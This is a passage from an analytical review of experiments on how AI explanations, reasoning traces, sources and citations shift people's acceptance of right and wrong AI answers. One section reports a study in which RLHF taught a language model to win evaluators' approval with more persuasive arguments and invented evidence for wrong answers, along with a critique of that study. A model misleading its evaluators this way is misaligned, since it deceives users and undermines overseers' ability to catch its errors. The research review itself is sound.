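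*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) describes a similar effect in 14 AI models that judged answers in place of people. When the models saw plausible explanations, their rejection rate fell by about 11 percentage points for right answers and by a similar amount for wrong ones. On average, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. Empty text in the form of an explanation made the models slightly stricter, so the effect depended on the content of the explanations. People may react differently.

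### Sixteen people thinking aloud

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. One question was whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves.

ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in nine. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.2 out of 7) as when they agreed with a right one (6.0). Participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. Their final answer improved in three of 47 cases and stayed the same in the rest.

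Many participants took explanations as a sign of reliability. One said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it". People most often doubted an answer because of contradictions or sources. One response included the claims that Paris had hosted the Games more often than Tokyo and that each city had hosted them twice. In another case, ChatGPT got the size of a Go board wrong in a puzzle about doubling grains of rice. The participant accepted the answer at first, then found the mistake by checking sources. Across both rounds, participants gave a correct final answer 11 times when ChatGPT's answer was wrong, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

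### The same answers with and without reasons

Kim and colleagues used these observations to choose which features to test in their experiment with 308 people. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, each on a different question, and received no feedback.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct final answers overall |
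|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Shown only Theta's answer, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because most people get these questions wrong. The differences between the rows are more informative than the agreement levels themselves.

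Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. When the response already had sources, adding an explanation raised agreement by about 6 points when Theta was right and about 9 when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, explanations lowered the acceptance threshold by about 0.25 in both comparisons. They changed discrimination between right and wrong answers by 0.06 on average, which could easily be chance. Sources raised discrimination by about 0.38 on average and barely changed the threshold.

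Explanations can still improve people's scores if the AI is right often enough. According to the performance formula, adding an explanation to a bare answer helps when the AI's accuracy is above about 29%, and adding one to an answer with sources helps above about 57%. These figures are rough and apply to unusually hard questions. They suggest that explanations from a mostly accurate chatbot would raise people's overall accuracy while leading them to accept more of its errors.

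Participants seem to have had trouble telling good arguments from bad ones. When a response had no sources, they rated how well it justified its answer at 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations also made them more confident and less inclined to ask follow-up questions, which might have exposed errors. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it gave one with an explanation.

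Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they had clicked on a source and 24% if they had not. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to click. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not true of everything chatbots cite.

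### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts just under half of them in Brazil. Another supported the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

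Participants agreed with wrong answers 83% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 70% when it contradicted itself and 73% when there was no explanation. Kim and colleagues conclude that contradictions can reduce the overreliance that explanations cause. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on explanations and sources, because the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions. People may have found those questions easier for other reasons. A better test would compare consistent and contradictory explanations for the same wrong answer.

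About seven in ten participants gave the AI's answer even when the explanation undermined it. Some may have already believed that answer, but many probably didn't compare the figures.

### Earlier experiments with law questions and fact-checking

Earlier studies had often found that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people it helped. In one study of fake reviews, people scored 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that made people accept more of its answers would have improved their scores, whether or not they understood the explanations.

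Their law school experiment, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, therefore used an AI about as accurate as people. It scored 65% on the 20 questions, and people working alone in a pilot study scored 67%. Each group of about 100 people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some groups also saw a short explanation. The researchers condensed the explanations for correct options from an exam preparation book, and one of them wrote arguments for the wrong options in the same style. Participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right.

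Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised people's accuracy by about a fifth compared with working alone, and adding explanations did not raise it significantly further. Explanations improved accuracy when the AI was right but reduced it when the AI was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. The same happened when people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. But for book reviews, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise the AI's mistakes on those reviews, so they may have learned to rely on it less. On the law questions, only 2% of participants whose comments the researchers analysed said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning.

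Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with the evidence behind them. They had 80 people judge 20 claims each, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia. Others saw ChatGPT's verdict and a short explanation based on those paragraphs, and a further group saw both. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly:

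| What people saw with the claim | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | not reported |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall, people scored 74% with explanations and 73% with the paragraphs, but took less than half as long with explanations. The difference in scores was much larger when ChatGPT was wrong. Based on the figures in the table, people would score higher with explanations than with the paragraphs only if ChatGPT were right more than about 70% of the time. This threshold is very uncertain because each group had only 16 people.

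The drop from 49% to 35% could come from ChatGPT's verdict as well as its explanations, because people who saw an explanation also saw the verdict, while the others saw only the claim. Kim and colleagues separated the two by also showing answers without explanations. Most of their participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers even without an explanation, and adding one raised agreement by only 5 to 9 points.

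Adding explanations to the Wikipedia paragraphs raised people's accuracy from 79% to 87% when ChatGPT was right and lowered it from 54% to 43% when it was wrong. Neither change was statistically significant, and Si and colleagues conclude that combining the two may be redundant. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added explanations to sources. Together, the results suggest that an explanation can make people more likely to accept the AI's answer even when they have the evidence.

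### More reliance without more trust

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants from 0 to 100 after reading each applicant's CV and seeing an algorithm's score. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as exam grades and English skills, had affected each score.

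The charts for the low scores contained visible errors. One showed English counting against an applicant whose CV described them as fluent. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to notice such mismatches and correct the scores. The charts had little effect on how closely people followed the accurate scores.

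Participants' ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones, and they trusted the algorithm less when its scores were wrong. They also made some decisions worse by moving away from accurate scores. People who saw the charts felt they understood the algorithm better (3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.6), but they didn't trust it more. Explanations can therefore increase reliance on errors without changing the trust people report on questionnaires.

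The charts had a small effect, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the inaccurate scores. Hunsicker and colleagues found this effect in an exploratory analysis after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed. Rating applicants is also less clear-cut than answering factual questions, and the "true" scores came from six graduate students in organisational psychology.

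### Making answers cheap to check

Explanations might fail in so many experiments because they don't help people check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. An argument for the answer may be enough even if it is unrelated to how the AI reached it, and an accurate account of the AI's process may be useless for checking the answer.

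Their main example is a maze. Finding a route may take a long time, but checking one that someone has drawn is quick. If an AI only states that a route exists, people have to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it draws the route, they can check whether the line crosses a wall. If it does, that route fails, but another might exist. Likewise, an AI may give a correct answer for a bad reason, and someone who rejects the reason may wrongly reject the answer too.

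Fok and Weld classified 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, this happened in only three, where people did just as well with the AI's answer and confidence but no explanation. The pattern supports their argument, but they classified the comparisons themselves after the results were known, and knowing whether an explanation helped could easily have influenced their judgment of whether it allowed checking.

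They also question the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the AI's answer turns out to be right. They think people should be judged by their strategy, and that relying on the AI is appropriate when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. By this standard, many of Kim and colleagues' participants behaved reasonably. Theta was right half the time, while people in the trial run had answered each question correctly less than half the time. Accepting all of Theta's answers would have scored 50%, more than participants scored without sources.

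Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, add to this argument that people weigh the effort of checking an answer or working it out themselves against the ease of accepting it. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as answering the question, they argue, many people will not check. They think this was true of many earlier experiments, including ones on reading comprehension.

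In five studies with 731 people, most participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route as a highlighted line, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the line did not detectably reduce how often people accepted wrong exits. On the largest mazes, people who saw the line accepted wrong exits less often and were more accurate.

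Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the line but took more effort to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. Offering 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance. In a small exploratory study, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

That last result would be hard to reproduce with factual questions. Software can easily detect a line crossing a wall, but to mark a false step in an answer about history, it would have to identify which step was false. Making an answer easier to check also doesn't guarantee that people will check it. Hunsicker and colleagues' participants could have compared five bars with a CV, yet the charts made them follow the errors more closely.

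### What a reader can verify

Fok and Weld think factual questions can be an exception to the usual failure of explanations if the explanation comes from a trusted source. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a reliable biography saying he was born in Ulm, the reader can confirm the answer at once. Highlighting a few enthusiastic phrases in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the writer may criticise the film elsewhere in the review.

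The Genghis Khan question in Pafla and colleagues' experiment looks like the Einstein example, but its highlighting worked more like the highlighting in the film review. Only the surrounding text showed that the answer was wrong, and reading it took about as much work as answering the question.

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found that explanations for answers to general questions helped people but could also mislead them into accepting wrong answers. On screen, longer extracts were more effective than single sentences, perhaps because they were more likely to include evidence against a wrong answer.

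A written justification without sources gives readers less to check. They can see whether its claims are consistent, but not whether they are true, unless they already know. A contradiction can reveal that something is wrong, but an answer can still be wrong when its justification is consistent. Readers could spot the error in the explanation about Brazil only because ChatGPT gave realistic populations. If it had put Brazil's population at 300 million, the arithmetic would have supported the wrong answer.

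Many of Si and colleagues' participants caught ChatGPT's errors because its explanation contradicted its answer. In one case, ChatGPT answered that it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. When people who had only the explanation judged a claim correctly even though ChatGPT was wrong, contradictions like this were the reason in 41% of cases. People who also had the Wikipedia paragraphs relied mainly on those (64%). As AI systems get better at writing consistent explanations, people without outside evidence may catch fewer of their errors.

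Law school questions are different because they give readers all the information they need to check an argument by reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on these questions than Bansal and colleagues did. Explanations written by a language model raised agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, they raised the share of people who found the right answer from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5% with these explanations, and was 55.5% with explanations written by experts.

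These explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The explanations may have set out the reasoning clearly enough for readers to find its flaws, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. Fok and Weld had classified the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' law experiment as ones that don't let people check the answer. If the newer explanations did let them, then people's ability to check an answer depends on how the explanation is written as well as on the kind of question.

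## Whether the explanations people trust are the ones that help them

In the 2024 experiment, people who rated the explanations as more helpful were slightly worse at judging the answers (*r* = −0.26). That correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show whether one person judges better or worse on the questions where they find the explanation helpful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati collected a rating with every verdict, so their results come closer to answering that.

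### Hard problems and four kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The graduates would know enough to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

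The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full reasoning trace is available. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, another saw the answer with the trace, and a third saw a short summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards. For one group, that model argued that the answer was correct (a one-sided explanation). For the other, it gave reasons why the answer might be correct and then why it might be incorrect (a two-sided explanation).

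In one problem, participants had to judge the AI's value for an integral, which was correct. The reasons given against it listed mistakes someone could make, such as a sign error that would lead to another option, but didn't identify any mistake in the AI's answer. An attentive reader could have noticed how weak these reasons were.

After each verdict, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. This is a narrower question than whether the reasoning helped them judge the answer, since someone could understand the reasoning and see that it was wrong.

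### Helpful ratings and correct verdicts

The percentages in the paper are precise enough to recover the number of verdicts behind them:

| Explanation | Rated helpful? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Yes | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 55.8% |
| Reasoning trace | No | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 66.7% |
| Summary of trace | Yes | 55 of 66 (83%) | 44 of 62 (71%) | 57.0% |
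| Summary of trace | No | 11 of 34 (32%) | 7 of 38 (18%) | 58.3% |
| One-sided | Yes | 66 of 84 (79%) | 49 of 82 (60%) | 59.6% |
| One-sided | No | 8 of 16 (50%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 50.0% |
| Two-sided | Yes | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) | 64.0% |
| Two-sided | No | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 50.9% |

People judged worse when they found a reasoning trace helpful, but better when they found a one-sided or two-sided explanation helpful. Finding a summary helpful made almost no difference. Whether finding an explanation helpful goes with better or worse judgment therefore seems to depend on the kind of explanation.

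People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. Palod and colleagues suggest that these readers thought the model had reasoned correctly and so assumed its answer was correct. When people did not find the trace helpful, they became suspicious and caught most of the errors. With a two-sided explanation, readers may find the explanation helpful and still reject the answer, because half of the explanation argues against it.

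The relation disappears when the four kinds of explanation are combined. People were much more likely to accept an answer when they found its explanation helpful (72%) than when they did not (38%), but their verdicts were correct about equally often (59.3% and 58.5%).

In signal detection terms, a helpful rating went with a much lower acceptance threshold (by about 0.9) and nearly the same discrimination (a *d′* of 0.5 compared with 0.4). Acceptance rose by about 34 percentage points for right answers and 32 for wrong ones, so with half the answers wrong, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. The 2024 participants already accepted most of the right answers, which may be why their correlation was negative.

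The ratings were also a poor guide to whether the AI was right. People rated as helpful 72% of the explanations for right answers and 66% of those for wrong answers.

Participants gave the rating after their verdict, so accepting an answer may itself have led some of them to call the reasoning helpful.

The samples are too small to establish whether helpful ratings go with more or fewer correct verdicts for each kind of explanation. For one-sided explanations, only 34 verdicts came with an unhelpful rating. With traces, helpful ratings went with 11 percentage points fewer correct verdicts, with an approximate 95% interval from 24 points fewer to 3 more. With two-sided explanations, they went with 13 points more, with an interval from 3 fewer to 29 more. These two results differ by 24 points, with an interval from about 3 to 45. That difference would be statistically significant on its own,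 but it is one of six such comparisons among the four kinds of explanation. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because each person gave eight verdicts.

### Whether only two-sided explanations improve judgement

Palod and colleagues conclude that two-sided explanations were the only kind that made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own results don't support this:

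| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 53.8% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 60.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 60.4% |

(The last column differs by up to about one point from what the acceptance rates imply, apparently because the paper's tables cover slightly different numbers of people.)

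Reasoning traces widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones as much as two-sided explanations did. With a trace, people accepted more right answers than they did without any explanation, but accepted wrong answers just as often. The paper nevertheless describes traces as pushing people to accept answers indiscriminately. According to the table, summaries led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones, although the paper describes two-sided explanations as the only kind that did.

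The paper is similarly inconsistent about "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. According to the introduction, traces and one-sided explanations raised it above the level for people who saw only the answer. In the results, however, the answer-only group had the highest false trust, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations, 41.9% for traces and 40.9% for two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues acknowledge the answer-only group's high rate in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

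People accepted about 65% of the answers when shown a trace and 57% when shown a two-sided explanation, the same share as with no explanation. The AI was wrong half the time in the experiment, so this difference didn't affect their scores. By the performance formula, traces would produce higher scores if the AI were right more than about half the time. If accepting a wrong answer were five times as bad as rejecting a right one, two-sided explanations would be the better choice unless the AI were right more than about 83% of the time. Two-sided explanations are better described as a way to keep people cautious than as the only explanation that informs them.

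These comparisons rest on about 200 verdicts per group. The gap with two-sided explanations is 15 points wider than with none, but an approximate 95% interval for that difference runs from −5 to +34. Even the four kinds of explanation combined are not clearly better than none. The paper's introduction calls some of the differences significant, but its results include no significance tests. A reliable test of whether accuracy rises from 53% to 60% would need about 90 people in each group. The data show that people with explanations judged somewhat better than chance, but they don't establish how the kinds of explanation rank.

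Reasons against an answer might also make people doubt it when they already know it is right. When participants said they knew the solution immediately, 80% of their verdicts were correct if they saw only the answer and 62% if they saw a two-sided explanation. The 62% seems to come from just 13 verdicts, so it is only a reason to investigate further. When participants thought they might be able to solve the problem given time, 47% of their verdicts were correct with the answer only and 64% with a two-sided explanation.

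### Predicting an image system's mistakes

An older experiment seems to show the opposite of the 2024 result. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) showed 90 people photographs with questions about them, such as "What is the man doing?", and asked them to predict whether an AI system would answer each question correctly. Most groups also saw explanations on some trials, such as a heatmap of the areas the system had given most weight or a description of the objects in those areas. On questions the system got wrong, people who said they relied more on the explanations tended to predict more accurately.

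In this experiment, "reliance" means how much participants said they had used the explanation. It does not mean accepting the system's answer, which they saw only after making their prediction. A participant could therefore rely heavily on an explanation without trusting the system, for example by seeing a heatmap on the wrong part of a photograph and predicting that the system would fail.

Alipour and colleagues report that people did well both when they relied entirely on the explanations and when they ignored them. Based on interviews, those who ignored the explanations seemed to have judged from memory of similar questions. Participants rated their reliance at the end of each trial, apparently after seeing the system's answer, so they may also have credited the explanations with predictions that turned out well.

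The helpfulness ratings agree much better with the later studies. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the system was right and worse predictions when it was wrong. The abstract reports only a strong correlation between ratings and accuracy, and the finding that higher-rated explanations were more misleading on the system's errors appears in the conclusion. This pattern would occur if explanations that seemed helpful made people expect the system to succeed.

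This study adds to the experiment with the exam problems because Alipour and colleagues asked for the helpfulness rating before the prediction, so people were not simply justifying a decision they had already recorded. They may still have made up their minds before rating. The explanations improved predictions overall, but the gain was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. Explanations can therefore help people spot failures, even though the explanations they like best are the wrong ones to follow when the system is wrong.

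### Long explanations

Ratings of helpfulness may follow how convincing an explanation seems, which depends partly on its length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or to trivia questions.

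A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and these are often a fair guide to whether it is right. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers and colleagues compared the model's own probability, which they call its confidence, with the probability that people estimated from the text. They looked at two differences:

- The **calibration gap** is how much worse people's estimates match the model's real accuracy than its own confidence does. To measure the mismatch, they sorted the estimates into bands and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right. Zero is a perfect match.
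- The **discrimination gap** is how much worse people are than the model at separating right answers from wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Mismatch, model's confidence | Mismatch, people's estimates | Separation, model's confidence | Separation, people's estimates |
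|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's main error was overestimating the models' accuracy. The calibration gap was small for GPT-4o, which answered the trivia questions, but the discrimination gap was large for all three models. A separation of 0.59 corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.3, compared with 1.66 in the 2024 experiment, where participants could see the passage. Without a passage, the explanations did very little to help people tell which answers were right.

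In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations and how sure they sounded. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions gave no reasoning, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in the answers when they saw short explanations than when they saw bare statements, and most confident with long explanations. But they scored 0.54 at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the analysis favoured there being no difference.

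Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the models wrote confident and doubtful explanations for every answer, whatever their actual confidence. The tone was therefore uninformative and may have distracted people. This applied equally at every length, so it doesn't explain why longer explanations were more convincing.

An explanation's tone can become useful if it follows the model's confidence. To estimate the effect, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to fit that confidence, such as a doubtful explanation for an answer to which the model had given a low probability. People's separation rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 across the three models, and the mismatch fell for each. The researchers chose the cut-offs for "low" and "high" confidence using the same data, which tends to exaggerate the improvement, although other cut-offs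 generally gave an improvement too.

Better estimates did not improve people's answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an option, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. In the cases where they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to replace them with correct ones.

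### Citations that nobody opens

People also trust answers more when they come with citations. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned each participant to get replies with no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, and others got citations to pages the system had found for someone else's questions.

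Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making the citations random lowered it by 0.27.

The abstract says that trust rises even when the citations are random. The estimates support this only weakly, because trust was only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with no citations. Based on the group sizes, an approximate 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.1 to +0.3. This interval treats the roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, though each person gave about ten. Random citations may therefore have raised trust slightly or not at all.

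Still, replacing a relevant source with an irrelevant one lowered the chatbot's rating by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, probably because few people checked the citations. Citations appeared as small numbers, so participants couldn't tell a relevant source from an irrelevant one unless they moved the mouse over the number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 replies that had citations, or about 10%.

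People gave lower trust ratings to the replies whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. On that view, people checked because they already had doubts, though what they found may also have lowered their trust. When people had checked a random citation, their average trust in the reply was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for replies without citations, a difference well within chance. Finding an irrelevant citation therefore seems to have removed any trust the citation had added, but it did not detectably lower people's trust in the chatbot's later replies.

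Ding and colleagues did not measure whether the replies were right, so their experiment can't show whether citations helped anyone judge them. Kim and colleagues found that real, mostly accurate sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The two results are compatible if the presence of a citation raises trust but only its content improves judgement. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, even the relevant pages were not the sources of the answers, because the system searched the web after the chatbot had replied and attached the top results.

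### Training on human approval

Developers train chatbots partly on what people like, so features that people like but that don't improve accuracy may become more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF could be one reason models write explanations that sound surer than they should, since people tend to prefer detailed ones.

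In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such training makes errors harder to catch. They had a small language model, Llama 2, answer questions about long stories and articles by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

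Then 35 paid evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers. They had the full passage but only three minutes, and earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one.

| | Reward from judgements of arguments: before | After | Reward from general preferences: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Mistaken verdicts overall | 42.9% | 58.5% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

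The evaluators approved of more answers after the model was trained (by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points), but the model was hardly more accurate. When the reward came from judgements of arguments, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so the change wasn't due to their spending less time.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. Some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and some cited invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. For one question about open-access publishing, the model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Many of Si and colleagues' participants had caught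 ChatGPT's errors by noticing the kind of contradiction that this training reduced.

How far this applies to ordinary chatbots is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but not for being right.

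When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. The same model stayed close to chance with the shortened passages, so the missing text mattered a great deal. Chandna and colleagues tested only the reward from general preferences. In a reply that they published with their critique, the original authors defend the set-up as realistic, arguing that many companies shorten texts in training to save computing power and that real evaluators often lack time to check long documents.

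The original experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens when training rewards persuasive arguments but not correct answers. It is weak evidence that ordinary training has the same effect, because a model that can find the correct answer may earn approval by giving it. Chandna and colleagues consider the danger plausible in principle, but they did not repeat the test with human evaluators, so it is unknown whether people would find the better-trained model's remaining errors harder to catch.

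## Ways of presenting answers that help people reject errors

A warning to doubt everything a chatbot writes would help people catch more of its errors, but would also lead them to reject more of its correct answers. A better presentation has to lower the rate at which people accept wrong answers (*f*) without lowering the rate at which they accept right ones (*h*). If both rates fall, people may only have become more sceptical.

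Paying people and giving them feedback helped them reject errors in Shaw and Nave's third study. Chatbot designers can rarely do either, but they can change what people see beside an answer, how the answer is worded and when it appears.

### Supplying the missing fact

People often can't reject an AI's error because the information they are shown doesn't reveal it. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) used questions that take two facts to answer, such as which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The AI answered Alicia Vikander and showed a paragraph about the film. To see the mistake, a reader also had to know that Vikander is Swedish.

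In the experiment, 95 people each judged ten answers from BERT, seven of which were right. One group saw only the paragraph containing the answer, while another also saw a background paragraph with the second fact. The background paragraph lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 61% to 47% and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged (89% and 88%). Because only three of the ten answers were wrong, overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

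Highlighting the key sentences had no added benefit, and people who saw the highlights accepted 46% of wrong answers. Background also seemed to raise people's confidence in their mistaken verdicts, from 3.55 to 3.89 out of 5.

Another group received useful background for some questions and an on-topic but unhelpful paragraph for the others. They accepted 93% of right answers with useful background but only 74% with the unhelpful kind. For wrong answers, the figures were 53% and 60%, a difference well within chance. A system that often fetched the wrong paragraph could therefore make people doubt correct answers. Goyal and colleagues avoided this problem in their main comparison by taking the background from a dataset that already marked which paragraphs each question needed, whereas a working system would have to find them itself.

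### Passages, articles and explanations

Irons and colleagues tested a system that did its own searching. In their task of checking details from science news articles, one group had the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most distinctive words with the AI's answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model. The group averages imply these acceptance rates:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Seconds per correct verdict |
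|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 86% | 46 |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 83% | 33 |
| Explanation | 98% | 60% | 81% | 25 |

Irons and colleagues recommend retrieved paragraphs as a good compromise between speed and accuracy. But people shown the paragraphs accepted both right and wrong answers less often than people shown the full article. In signal detection terms, all three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones (*d′* between 1.8 and 2.0). The paragraphs made people somewhat stricter about accepting answers, and the explanations made them much more lenient.

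Whether paragraphs or explanations work better therefore depends on the AI's accuracy. Paragraphs score higher on the performance formula when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time, and explanations score higher above that. The threshold rises to about 94% if accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one.

The instructions may also have made participants more lenient. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it seemed correct. The researchers had actually asked that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Participants who thought the check was independent had good reason to accept the answers it supported.

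The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as where a study took place, but on lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than those with explanations. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it makes sense, because a short text can leave out what a reader needs to check a long answer.

### Putting doubt into words

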